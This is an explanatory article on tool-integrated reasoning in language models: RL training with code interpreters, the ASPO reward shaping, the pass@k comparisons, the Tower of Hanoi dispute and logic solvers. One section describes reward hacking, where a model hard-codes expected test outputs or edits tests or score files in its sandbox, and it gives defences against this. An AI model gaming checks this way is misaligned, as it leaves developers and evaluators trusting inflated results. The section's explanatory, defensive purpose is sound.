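This kind of training needs a service to run the code as well as a model. Shang and colleagues trained on batches of 512 problems with 32 attempts at each, or 16,384 sessions, and one step could produce 45,000 calls to the interpreter. They spread the calls over the CPUs of a cluster with 64 GPUs, and results came back in 0.3 seconds on average. The whole training run took a week. Feng and colleagues used a pool of sandboxes, each taking a new program whenever it had capacity.

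Li, Zou and Liu first tried a very fast executor that was not isolated from the training system, so a crash in the model's code could have stopped the whole run. They replaced it with a slightly slower sandbox. On their eight graphics processors, a training step took 118 seconds without code, 237 seconds when the model could run one program per answer, and 288 seconds when it could run two. Allowing the second program raised average accuracy by about 2 points.

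Models come to rely on the interpreter during this training. By the end, ReTool's model wrote code for nearly 98% of questions, and its answers had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. When Bai and colleagues took the interpreter away from their trained model, its performance dropped sharply. A text-only score for such a model is therefore a poor guide to how well it could have done if trained to work in text.

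### The bonus that punished right answers

Rewarding only the final answer does not discourage errors along the way. Shang and colleagues found that with ordinary group-relative training, 10% to 15% of the interpreter calls in successful sessions still contained errors. Li, Zou and Liu tried deducting 0.5 from the reward when code failed to run, but saw no improvement. They suspect that the penalty pushed the model towards code too simple to solve the problem.

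Shang and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed which attempts the model learned from. They generated 32 attempts per problem and trained on 16, choosing incorrect attempts at random and favouring the correct ones with the fewest errors. Errors then continued to fall, and answers became shorter.

Other researchers want more detailed rewards. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, argue that matching final answers gives too little feedback for learning to use tools. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that they score the tool's name, the names of its inputs and the inputs' values separately, and that another system, THOR, rewards each piece of code that runs as well as the final answer.

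Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, trained a model that tended to do most of its reasoning in text and call the interpreter only near the end. To encourage it to experiment with code earlier, they gave right answers a small bonus for an early first call and a small deduction for a late one. This change made training unstable, and the reward collapsed.

The cause is the formula for advantage. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are right, with first calls after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. With a very small bonus, the rewards might be 1.027, 1.009, 0.991 and 0.973. Subtracting the average removes the 1 that each attempt earned for being right, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation greatly enlarges the small differences that remain. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

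Two right answers now get negative advantages, as if they had failed. The slowest gets a lower advantage than a wrong answer gets in a group where half the attempts succeed. Shrinking the bonus wouldn't help, because a bonus a tenth of the size produces the same advantages.

Lin and Xu's repair, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), calculates the advantage from correctness first and adds the adjustment for timing afterwards:

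new advantage = *A* + δ × (position of first call − average position) ÷ average answer length

Here *A* is the advantage for a correct answer. The constant δ is negative, so the adjustment rewards early code calls. ASPO limits the adjustment to a fraction *k* of *A* and applies it only to correct answers that contain code.

In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, *A* is 1 for the right ones. Suppose the right answers make their first calls after 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, and their average length is 8,000 tokens. With δ = −2, the adjusted value is 1.375 for the answer with the earlier call and 0.625 for the other. With *k* = 0.7, the adjusted value of a right answer in this group cannot fall below 0.3. If all four attempts are right, *A* is 0 and so is the adjustment.

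With ASPO, the first code call came an average of about 1,000 tokens into the answer, down from about 4,000, and the number of code rounds rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME did not change. Lin and Xu rightly present ASPO as a safe way to steer a model's behavior, but their results give no reason to think that using code earlier and more often makes a model better at these problems. The extra rounds also take time to run.

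### When text is better

Some problems need no code, and a model has to recognise them. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) reports that model-written code did not always beat reasoning in text, even on tasks that a program could have solved. Stronger models were not reliably better at choosing between the two. Summarising this work, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that GPT-3.5, a weaker model, tended to use the interpreter more and scored higher as a result. Neither code alone nor text alone gave the best accuracy. One proposed remedy is to solve the problem both ways and combine the answers.

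Those were models from 2024 and earlier, but later work also finds that the choice between code and prose depends on the task. Code does best on algorithmic problems. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 40 such tasks. Running code beat reasoning in prose by 31.6 percentage points. When the model wrote code but worked out the result itself, the difference from prose was only 0.15 points. As in Gao and colleagues' ablations, the gain depended on running the code.

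Bai and colleagues found large gains from code in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but very small ones in geometry, where the hard part is setting up the figure correctly.

Using code can help or hurt when a model answers questions about charts. *Visual Programmability* (2025) describes a task that called for a rough comparison on a complicated scientific plot. A model that always used code made up a table of data to calculate with and got the answer wrong. A model that could choose whether to use code compared the curves directly and got it right. On a simpler chart that called for an exact figure, the model that could choose used code and succeeded, while a text-only model estimated the figure visually and failed. These two cases were hand-picked, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

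Pushing a model to use code can also affect training. In *AIR* (2026), which deals with questions about images, a model that used tools aggressively soon stopped gaining reward, and its output grew steadily more random. A model that decided for itself when to use code earned a moderate reward and stayed stable.

Reasoning longer in text before writing the code does not reliably improve results. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues made Qwen3-8B continue reasoning by inserting a word at the point where it would have stopped. Inserting "let" twice raised its score on optimisation problems from 20.0% to 23.2%, but inserting "wait" twice lowered its score on search problems from 58.4% to 55.0%.

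### Programs that call tools and other models

An agent normally acts by writing a structured request that names one tool and its inputs. CodeAct, a method for building agents, has the model write Python instead. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* explains that this removes the need for a custom wrapper around each tool.

Programmatic tool calling applies the same idea to a developer's existing tools, by making them available as functions that the model's program can call. Suppose Olivia has 50 receipts and wants to know the total. With ordinary tool calls, the harness puts every receipt into the model's context. At 400 tokens each, that comes to 20,000 tokens, and the model still has to add up the amounts. With programmatic calling, it can write:

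```python
total = 0
for receipt in receipts:
    total += read_receipt(receipt)["amount"]
print(total)
```

The program returns only the total to the model. Leaving out the receipts reduces what the model has to process, but the model then can't detect that one of them is in euros. The program could check the currency, but only if the model included that check when writing it.

Recursive language models use this approach for documents that are too long to read reliably in one go. The harness stores the document as a variable in the interpreter, and the model writes code that searches it, splits it into pieces and makes further language model calls to answer questions about the pieces. The program then combines the answers.

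According to *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), a recursive language model from 2025 still performed well at a million tokens on OOLONG, a test of long inputs. Models that read the whole text in a single pass got substantially worse at that length.

A loop guarantees that the system processes every piece, but the model can still misread some, and the risk adds up as it does in Chain of Code. If the model is 99% accurate on each piece and its errors are independent, it has about a 13% chance of reading 200 pieces without a mistake. Reading them also takes 200 extra model calls. Recursive calls therefore suit questions where a few small errors are acceptable or a second program can check the pieces.

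### Passing the check without doing the task

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever behaviour is rewarded, and in these systems software assigns the reward. For maths problems, a checker compares the final answer with a stored one. For programming tasks, the executor can run the model's program against a set of tests, so the same software both runs the program and scores it.

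Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. One test expects [1, 2] to give 3, and the other expects [5] to give 5. This function passes both:

```python
def add_up(numbers):
    return 3 if len(numbers) == 2 else 5
```

If the tests use only one list, a program that simply returns the expected answer for that list earns the full reward, though it is useless for any other. If the sandbox allows it, a model might also edit the tests or the file that records the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the check without doing the task. This doesn't require any intention to cheat. If the model happens to write such a program once and the checker accepts it, training makes similar programs more likely.

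Group-relative advantage makes the problem worse on hard tasks, because the rarer a success is, the more strongly training reinforces it. If half the attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1. If only one attempt in 16 passes, it gets +3.87, and on a task that the model can't yet solve properly, that attempt may well have passed by using a trick.

This worry is one reason Feng and colleagues and Shang and colleagues reward only the final answer. Extra rewards for good behaviour give a model more ways to earn reward without solving the problem. If early code earned a bonus, for example, the model could open every answer with a program that prints 1. Lin and Xu checked a large number of ASPO's answers by hand and found no cases of this, although a check of samples can miss rare behaviour.

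Checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution, and it can also reject correct answers. Shang and colleagues found that current checkers struggle to recognise (*a* + *b*)(*b* + *c*)(*c* + *a*) and (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *b*)(*b* + *a*) as the same expression, so they trained only on problems with whole-number answers. Such answers are easier to compare but also easier to guess.

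The checker must also be inaccessible to the code it checks. Shang and colleagues moved answer checking onto the service that ran the model's programs because slow checks were delaying training. This keeps the graphics processors busy, but a program that could interfere with other jobs on the service might reach the checker or the stored answers. Developers can lower the risk by keeping tests and answers where the model's code can't access them, and by scoring the final program on tests withheld from the model. The same precautions apply when they test a finished model, because cheating would inflate its score.

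## Why running code extends what a model can solve

Training a model to use an interpreter raises its scores. This could be because the interpreter makes the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, or because it lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Lin and Xu argue that it does let models solve new problems, in the August 2025 paper that introduced their training method ASPO. They give two proofs and an experiment. Both proofs need repairs, but the idea behind the second proof is sound, and the experiment mostly supports it.

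### What a model can produce

Lin and Xu start from a limit of reinforcement learning, which cannot reward a solution that the model never produces. Wu and colleagues call this limit the "invisible leash."

To state this exactly, let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model, given the problem *x*, produces the complete sequence *y*, including any code and results. Such a sequence is a trajectory. The model's **support** is the set of trajectories it can produce at all:

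supp(*p*) = {*y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) > 0}

Wu and colleagues' result is that the support of the trained model lies within the support of the model before training.

Plain support is too generous to be much use. A language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so nearly any text is in its support, including a brilliant proof that it would take longer than the age of the universe to produce by chance. **Empirical support** therefore counts only trajectories whose probability reaches some threshold ε (epsilon):

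supp_ε(*p*) = {*y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ ε}

In their first theorem, Lin and Xu state that for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of a text-only model is a strict subset of that of a model with a tool, so the model with the tool can produce everything the text-only model can, and more.

### Guessing three bits

Access to a random oracle extends what a model can solve. The oracle is an imaginary box that answers each new input with a random string of *m* bits and gives the same string whenever it receives that input again. Suppose the problem is to report the box's answer to a particular input. A model that can call the box gets the answer by calling it, while a text-only model has to guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

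With *m* = 3, there are eight possible strings, from 000 to 111. If the model with the tool produces a certain correct solution 40% of the time, the text-only model produces it with probability 0.4 × 1/8, or 5%. If ε is 10%, the solution is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text-only model. With *m* = 20, the text-only model's chance drops to about 4 in 10 million.

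The calculation is right, but the problem was built to be impossible to solve without the random oracle. No procedure leads from the input to the answer, so reasoning for longer doesn't help. Every step of a Python program, by contrast, follows known rules, so a model could in principle work through the same steps in text. Lin and Xu present the random oracle as an idealised version of hash functions such as SHA-256, which scrambles data into 256 bits. But SHA-256 has a published procedure that a person could follow with pencil and paper.

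Lin and Xu informally extend the proof to search engines, which it fits better than interpreters. A model cannot work out this morning's exchange rate by reasoning, so it has to look it up or guess.

### Declining the tool

The theorem also requires that a model with a tool can still produce everything it could produce without one. Lin and Xu argue that it can, because the model can always ignore the tool and write what it would have written anyway. However, they show this only for plain support, and the theorem is about empirical support.

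Suppose a text-only model produces a particular solution in 10% of its attempts. After training with an interpreter, it writes code in 95% of its attempts and behaves as before in the other 5%, so the old solution's probability falls to 0.5%. The solution is still in the plain support, but with ε at 1% it is no longer in the empirical support. This loss does not occur if the two models have identical weights and prompts, because a trajectory without a tool call then keeps its probability. In practice, developers usually change the prompt, the weights or both.

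Real models sometimes use a tool when they should not, so having one may make them do worse. This would never happen to a model that could decline the tool at no loss. *The Reasoning Trap* reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased tool hallucination, which it tested by giving models either no tool or only irrelevant ones. The increase occurred even when models were trained on tasks without tools, such as mathematics. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found that reasoning with tools did not necessarily beat an ordinary chain of thought when problems contained distracting material.

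### Ten million cases in a few dozen tokens

Lin and Xu's second argument is about length. Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number up to ten million. Once the check itself is defined, the program is short:

```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 10_000_001):
    if passes_check(n):
        count += 1
print(count)
```

A model that writes out the same search in words ("For *n* = 1, I perform the check…") might use ten tokens for each number, or 100 million in total, which is a hundred times what fits in a million-token context. Raising the search limit from ten million to a hundred million would add 900 million tokens to the written version but only one digit to the program.

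Lin and Xu group trajectories that use the same core algorithm into one strategy. They define a strategy as being in a model's **feasible support** under a token budget *B* if the model can produce at least one trajectory that follows it and uses no more than *B* tokens. This count includes the prompt, everything the model writes and everything that passes to and from the tool.

In their second theorem, Lin and Xu claim that for any non-trivial class of algorithmic problems, there is a problem size *n*_B such that for any budget *B*, the text-only model's feasible support is a strict subset of that of the model that runs code. Read literally, this is false, because no single size is too large for every budget. If ten million cases take 100 million tokens, a budget of 200 million covers them. The proof shows instead that for any budget, there is a size that exceeds it, and the subscript in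 *n*_B suggests that this is what Lin and Xu meant. The budget also has to be large enough to hold the program, and the text version has to grow with the size of the problem while the program doesn't.

With these repairs the theorem holds, but it applies to individual strategies, and a problem can have more than one. A model can't feasibly add the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one by one in text, but it can get the sum, 50,000,005,000,000, in a single line if it remembers the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

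The number of tokens a program needs can grow with the size of the problem. Lin and Xu give the example of solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with one call to a Python library. The call takes a few tokens, but the equations contain a million coefficients. If these are already in a file, or the program can generate them from a rule, the program stays short. If the model has to write them out, they use up its token budget.

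Running time is also a limit. A loop over 2⁸⁰ cases takes only a few tokens to write, but at a billion cases a second it would run for about 38 million years. A model with an interpreter still needs a reasonably efficient algorithm, although it can use a far less efficient one than a model working in text.

### Up to 256 attempts

To test the theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with an interpreter on 10,000 maths problems. They compared it with a text-only Qwen3-8B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH collection, sampling 256 attempts per problem.

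Their measure is **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts are right, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With one right answer in four attempts, pass@1 is 25%, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%, and pass@4 is 100%. A low *k* measures how reliable a model is. A high *k* comes closer to measuring what it can solve at all, which makes it a rough stand-in for empirical support.

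| Test | Text-only, pass@1 | With code, pass@1 | Text-only, pass@256 | With code, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

In Lin and Xu's experiment, the model with code stayed ahead of the model without it at every number of attempts *k* up to 256. If the interpreter only made the model more reliable, the gap should close as *k* grows. Yue and colleagues had found that a model trained with reinforcement learning in text did better than the original model on a first attempt, but the original overtook it with enough attempts.

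Omni-MATH is better evidence than AIME about the limit of what a model can solve. With code, 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems (about 79) became solvable and 1.8% (about 9) stopped being solvable. On AIME, the results with and without code at 256 attempts differ by only two problems in one year and three in the other. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

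Some of these changes are due to luck. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 256. The nine losses therefore don't prove that the model lost any ability by using the interpreter, and some of the 79 gains may also be luck. But luck alone would not produce so many more gains than losses.

Code also helped on problems that needed little calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem from 1 to 5 by how far a standard algorithm would solve it. On the least computational problems, rated 2.5 or lower, the model with code was still about 9 points ahead of the model without it at 256 attempts. In one example, the model needed a bound that held for every choice of four positive numbers, and a simple case suggested √3. Before trying to prove this guess, the model tested it with a small calculation in Python, finding the roots of several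 cubic equations to see whether any choice gave a lower value. None did, and the model then argued for √3 algebraically.

Another problem can be solved either by running a program or by reasoning alone. A polygon has *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of length *b*, where *a* and *b* differ, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius *a* + *b*. The task is to count the possible pairs (*m*, *n*) if neither number exceeds 100. The model reduced this to checking whether a certain equation has a solution for each pair, and Python tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940. The same count follows from a proof that the equation has a solution exactly when one of the numbers is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940. The interpreter let the model use a strategy that would be far too long to carry out in text, but a text-only model could also have solved the problem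 if it found the shortcut.

### The tool or the training?

The pass@k comparison doesn't separate the effect of the interpreter from the effect of training. The model with code had gone through reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, while the text-only model was Qwen3-8B without that training. Lin and Xu did train a text-only version on the same problems, but they used it to compare ordinary accuracy, not pass@k.

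Yue and colleagues found that training in text did not help at high *k*, which suggests that training alone would not have produced the gap at 256 attempts. But this is an inference from other experiments. A more direct test would measure pass@k for trained and untrained models, each with and without the interpreter.

Bai and colleagues come closer to isolating the tool's effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 27.3% on five maths tests when it reasoned in text and 40.2% when it could run code, with no further training in between. On the difficult OlymMATH set, its score rose from 3.4% to 18.4%. This is good evidence that the interpreter itself helps, but average accuracy doesn't show which problems the model couldn't solve without it.

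Lin and Xu also cut off every answer at 16,384 tokens. In Shang and colleagues' comparison, the larger Qwen3-14B averaged nearly that many when it reasoned in text, so the limit probably cut off many of the smaller model's text answers. Part of the gap may therefore come from the limit, which fits the second theorem well but also means that a text-only model with a higher limit might solve some of the 79 problems.

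### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Two months before Lin and Xu's paper, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had started a debate about almost the same question with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size and did not let them use tools. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the model had to write out every move.

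On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and began to fail with eight, which take 255. Every model's accuracy fell to about zero on every puzzle as the puzzles got harder. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models have a fundamental limit.

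Some replies concerned the test itself. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated that a move takes about eight tokens. The 8,191 moves for 13 disks would then take 65,528 tokens, which is more than the 64,000 that the models could write. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there, which is impossible to arrange with six or more pairs and a boat for three.

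Both objections were fair, and Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version. But the objections don't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. At eight tokens a move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,000 tokens, and the models typically made their first error around move 40. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, and most models failed that too.

Khan and colleagues also pointed out that even a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time has only a 44% chance of completing 8,191 moves, but the models in the test were much less accurate. If the chance of an error were the same at every move, a first error around move 40 would suggest an accuracy of about 97.5% per move. A model that accurate would complete 255 moves about once in 600 attempts.

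Later work suggests that the errors also become more frequent as the solution gets longer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested 12 models on puzzles that require an exact series of rearrangements. They model the chance of an error at step *d* as

ε(*d*) = ε₀ + γ*d*/*L*

Here ε is an error rate, unlike the threshold in Lin and Xu's theorem. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, their values give an error rate that starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The chance of getting *m* steps right is at most exp(−0.02*m* − 0.001*m*(*m* + 1)/2). This upper bound is 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, close to the 78% and 34% that Guo and colleagues measured. With a constant error rate of 2%, the bound for 30 steps would be 55%.

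The formula describes the decline well, but the cause of the decline is less certain. Guo and colleagues think the model's attention to earlier states becomes diluted as the text grows, but the part of this effect they could measure accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors. Training a model on solutions of the ideal length added only 0.9 points. The models scored between 76% and 94% with tools, compared with 17% to 42% when working in text.

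### What the interpreter changed

Other replies to Shojaee and colleagues let the models write programs. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes asking several models for a function in Lua, a programming language, that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did very well and used under 5,000 tokens each, though the test was only preliminary. In Python, such a function might look like this:

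```python
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("Move disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

hanoi(15, 0, 1, 2)
```

To move 15 disks, the function first moves the upper 14 out of the way, then the largest disk, then the 14 back on top, and it moves each smaller stack the same way. It prints 32,767 moves. Changing 15 to 20 makes it print over a million, without adding any tokens to the program.

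Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, ran a fuller comparison with two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, giving each five attempts per puzzle. Here are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Puzzle | In text | Writes code and simulates it | Python runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks | 5/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| Blocks World, 13 blocks | 0/5 | 1/5 | 5/5 |
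| Checker Jumping, 3 checkers a side | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

Writing code helped little unless the code was run, as in PAL's ablation without an interpreter. With Python, all four models solved the 13-disk puzzle, including the two ordinary ones, and each model's score on a given puzzle was the same at every size from 3 to 13. A correct program works for any number of disks and a wrong one usually fails for all of them, whereas each extra move written out in text is another chance for error.

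At least one of these results is unreliable. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved River Crossing with 7 to 13 pairs in four out of five attempts, but they say they kept the original boat sizes, which make those versions impossible to solve. Either the boat was larger than they say or the solutions were marked incorrectly.

The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so a model may simply remember the program. Khan and colleagues provide a less familiar case, a solvable version of River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Working only in text, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and in some runs it called such solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, its first plan for 20 pairs was also wrong, but it simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, also using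 Python, solved the versions with up to five pairs by searching through the possibilities, but at 20 pairs it turned to a faulty shortcut and ran it without noticing the fault. These are individual sessions, so they can't show how often either model would succeed, but they do show that access to an interpreter doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that they had banned tools deliberately. They compared their test to an integration exam, in which the teacher already has the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. In their view, tools raise a model's scores without improving its reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) offers some support for this view. It found that models with tools scored up to 19.3 points higher on final answers, but their reasoning was shallower.

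The exam comparison is reasonable for testing what a model can do alone, and the text-only results are good evidence that these models were poor at carrying out long, exact procedures. But Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't reliably perform a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. On the Tower of Hanoi, at least, the same models that failed at nine disks in text wrote programs that solved 13. A program can state the procedure in a few lines however many steps it has, while a text answer has to write out every step, which is Lin and Xu's point about token budgets.

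Checker Jumping is the exception, because none of the four models solved it even once with Python. The player has to swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping, and with three on each side the solution takes 15 moves. The board has only 140 possible arrangements, so a simple search program could try them all almost instantly. Song and colleagues take the failures as a sign that the models still can't do some reasoning tasks, but they don't report whether the programs were wrong or printed correct moves in a form that the marking software didn't accept.

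## Logic solvers and proof checkers in the interpreter's place

A model using Python to solve Checker Jumping has to write the search as well as describe the puzzle, and Python guarantees only that it has followed the program's instructions. A logic solver does the search itself, working out what follows from a set of facts, so its answer is right if the facts are right. A proof checker takes a theorem and a proof, and accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Neither can check whether the facts or the theorem match what the user meant.

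### Stating the facts and leaving out the steps

Suppose Olivia and Ben have $23 between them, and Olivia has $5 more than Ben. To find Olivia's share with ordinary Python arithmetic, a model has to rearrange this into something like `(23 + 5) / 2`. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, had the model write down only the facts, which here would be:

```
olivia + ben = 23
olivia = ben + 5
```

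Z3, a solver developed by Microsoft, then calculates that Olivia has $14. Program of Thoughts had already used an algebra library for some equations, but Z3 also handles logical rules, so Ye and colleagues could use the same method for puzzles from law school admission tests and questions about family relationships.

With Codex, SatLM did about as well as PAL on GSM8K (71.8% against 72.7%). On a subset of GSM8K whose solutions involve systems of equations, SatLM scored 69.4% and PAL scored 43.4%. The solver helps most when the wording of a problem doesn't suggest which step to take first.

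Ye and colleagues also had the model write the same kind of description and then solve it in prose. This approach scored 54.5% on the equation problems, 8 points more than ordinary chain of thought and 15 points less than with the solver. Among the equation problems that only the solver got right, nearly three quarters of the model's failures were bad plans, and the rest were bad arithmetic.

A solver can also detect some mistakes that Python can't. Its response depends on what the model got wrong:

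| What the model writes | What the solver finds |
|---|---|
| olivia + ben = 23, olivia = ben + 5 | Olivia has $14 |
| olivia = ben + 5 | More than one answer fits |
| olivia = ben + 5, ben = olivia + 5 | No answer fits |
| olivia + ben = 23, ben = olivia + 5 | Olivia has $9 |

If no answer fits, or more than one does, the system can decline to answer. In the last row, the model has swapped Olivia and Ben, so the solver returns the wrong answer without any warning.

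On the equation problems, SatLM failed 30.6% of the time. The solver reported a problem in about a third of those failures and returned a wrong answer in the rest. On a test about family relationships, it caught three quarters of the failures. The solver therefore gives much more protection when a typical mistake makes the facts contradictory or incomplete.

### Is Harry a person?

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a theorem prover called Prover9, which answers "True", "False" or "Uncertain". In one example, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read the book *Walden*, and the question is whether Harry gains knowledge.

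The model translated the premises and the conclusion like this:

```
all x. all y. (Person(x) & Reads(x, y) & Book(y) -> Gains(x, Knowledge))
Reads(Harry, Walden)
Conclusion: Gains(Harry, Knowledge)
```

To apply the rule to Harry and *Walden*, the prover needs three facts: Person(Harry), Reads(Harry, Walden) and Book(Walden). It has only the second, so it can't derive the conclusion. It can't derive the opposite either, because no premise rules out Harry gaining knowledge. It therefore returns "Uncertain".

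This is the correct answer to the question the prover received. Olausson and colleagues point out that the formulas don't state that Harry is a person, which any human reader would assume. The printed formulas also omit the fact that *Walden* is a book, although the premise includes it. With both facts added, the prover returns "True".

Models can supply such facts while they translate. Ye and colleagues found that Codex could add, for example, that red is a primary colour. But the solver treats an added fact like any other premise, so if the fact is false, the solver will derive false conclusions from it.

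Olausson and colleagues compared LINC with chain of thought on 182 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic questions written by experts, using GPT-4 for both. Missing facts led LINC to answer "Uncertain" more often, 57% of the time against 41% for chain of thought. When LINC answered "True" or "False", it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for chain of thought, but it correctly identified only 60% of the true and false conclusions, against 75%. Overall accuracy was similar, at 72.5% for LINC and 75.3% for chain of thought. LINC would be the better choice where a wrong "True" or "False" does more harm than an unnecessary "Uncertain".

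The two methods also failed on mostly different problems. Of the 74 problems that at least one method got wrong, only 21 were missed by both, and 16 of those were ambiguous or contained errors. Chain of thought made mistakes that a prover cannot make. In one case, GPT-4 found no evidence that platypuses are reptiles and judged the claim false, although the premises left it uncertain.

LINC did much better on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles in short, computer-generated sentences. With GPT-4 it scored 98.3%, 26 points above chain of thought, and its score stayed near that level as the required proofs got longer.

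### What an error message can repair

LINC and SatLM translate each problem without feedback. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) added a repair loop. If the solver can't parse the formulas, the harness sends them back to the model with the error message and some examples of common mistakes, and the model tries again, up to a set number of times.

Repair raised the share of GPT-4's FOLIO translations that Prover9 could run from 79.9% to 85.8%. The accuracy of those that ran stayed about the same, at 80.4% before repair and 79.9% after, because error messages help only with formulas that break the language's syntax rules. In one puzzle, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote `Dan > Eve`, which is valid syntax and so triggers no error message.

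The results before repair give a rough measure of how often GPT-4 mistranslated a problem:

| Test | Formulas that ran | Right answers among those | Logic-LM overall | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100.0% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 98.8% |
| ProofWriter | 99.0% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 68.1% |
| FOLIO | 79.9% | 80.4% | 78.9% | 70.6% |
| LogicalDeduction | 100.0% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 75.3% |
| AR-LSAT | 32.6% | 60.0% | 43.0% | 35.1% |

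The solver makes no deduction errors, so when formulas run but give a wrong answer, the error is in either the translation or the question. This happened between 12% and 40% of the time. The true rate of mistranslation may be higher, because the questions are multiple-choice and a wrong formula can lead to the right option by chance.

Pan and colleagues write that Logic-LM significantly outperforms chain of thought on all five datasets, but on PrOntoQA, GPT-4 did far better with chain of thought than with Logic-LM. The overall score on AR-LSAT, a set of law school admission puzzles, is a poor measure of the solver because only a third of the formulas ran, and Logic-LM fell back on chain of thought for the rest.

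These results come from models that are several generations old. Reasoning models have since become much better at long deductions in text, so the solver's advantage on short puzzles has probably shrunk, as PAL's did on school problems. Translation into formal language is still difficult, though, and the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists the consistency and efficiency of this translation among the key challenges.

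### Proposing steps and checking them

A solver can finish a logic puzzle by itself, but difficult mathematics has too many possible steps for it to try them all. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof each use a neural network to suggest promising steps and symbolic software to check them.

AlphaGeometry has a deduction engine that derives everything it can from a diagram. If that doesn't prove the theorem, a language model adds a point or a line to the diagram, and the engine runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then derive that triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal. A useless addition wastes time, but it can't lead the engine to a false conclusion.

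The first version of AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, solved 25 of 30 past geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. Its deduction engine alone solved 14. According to Yang and colleagues, AlphaGeometry did better than the average Olympiad contestant. The engine also produced the proofs that the language model was trained on, so the system didn't need a large collection of proofs written by people.

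AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that covers mathematics much more broadly. Its search goes like this:

1. Lean gives the network the current goals, which are the statements that still need a proof.
2. The network proposes possible next steps and estimates how promising the position is.
3. Lean tries each step and returns either the new goals or an error.
4. The search continues from the most promising positions until no goals remain.

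To prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, for example, the network might propose treating even and odd numbers separately. Lean then replaces the original goal with two, one for each case. If the network proves only the even case, Lean doesn't accept the proof because the goal for odd numbers is still unproved.

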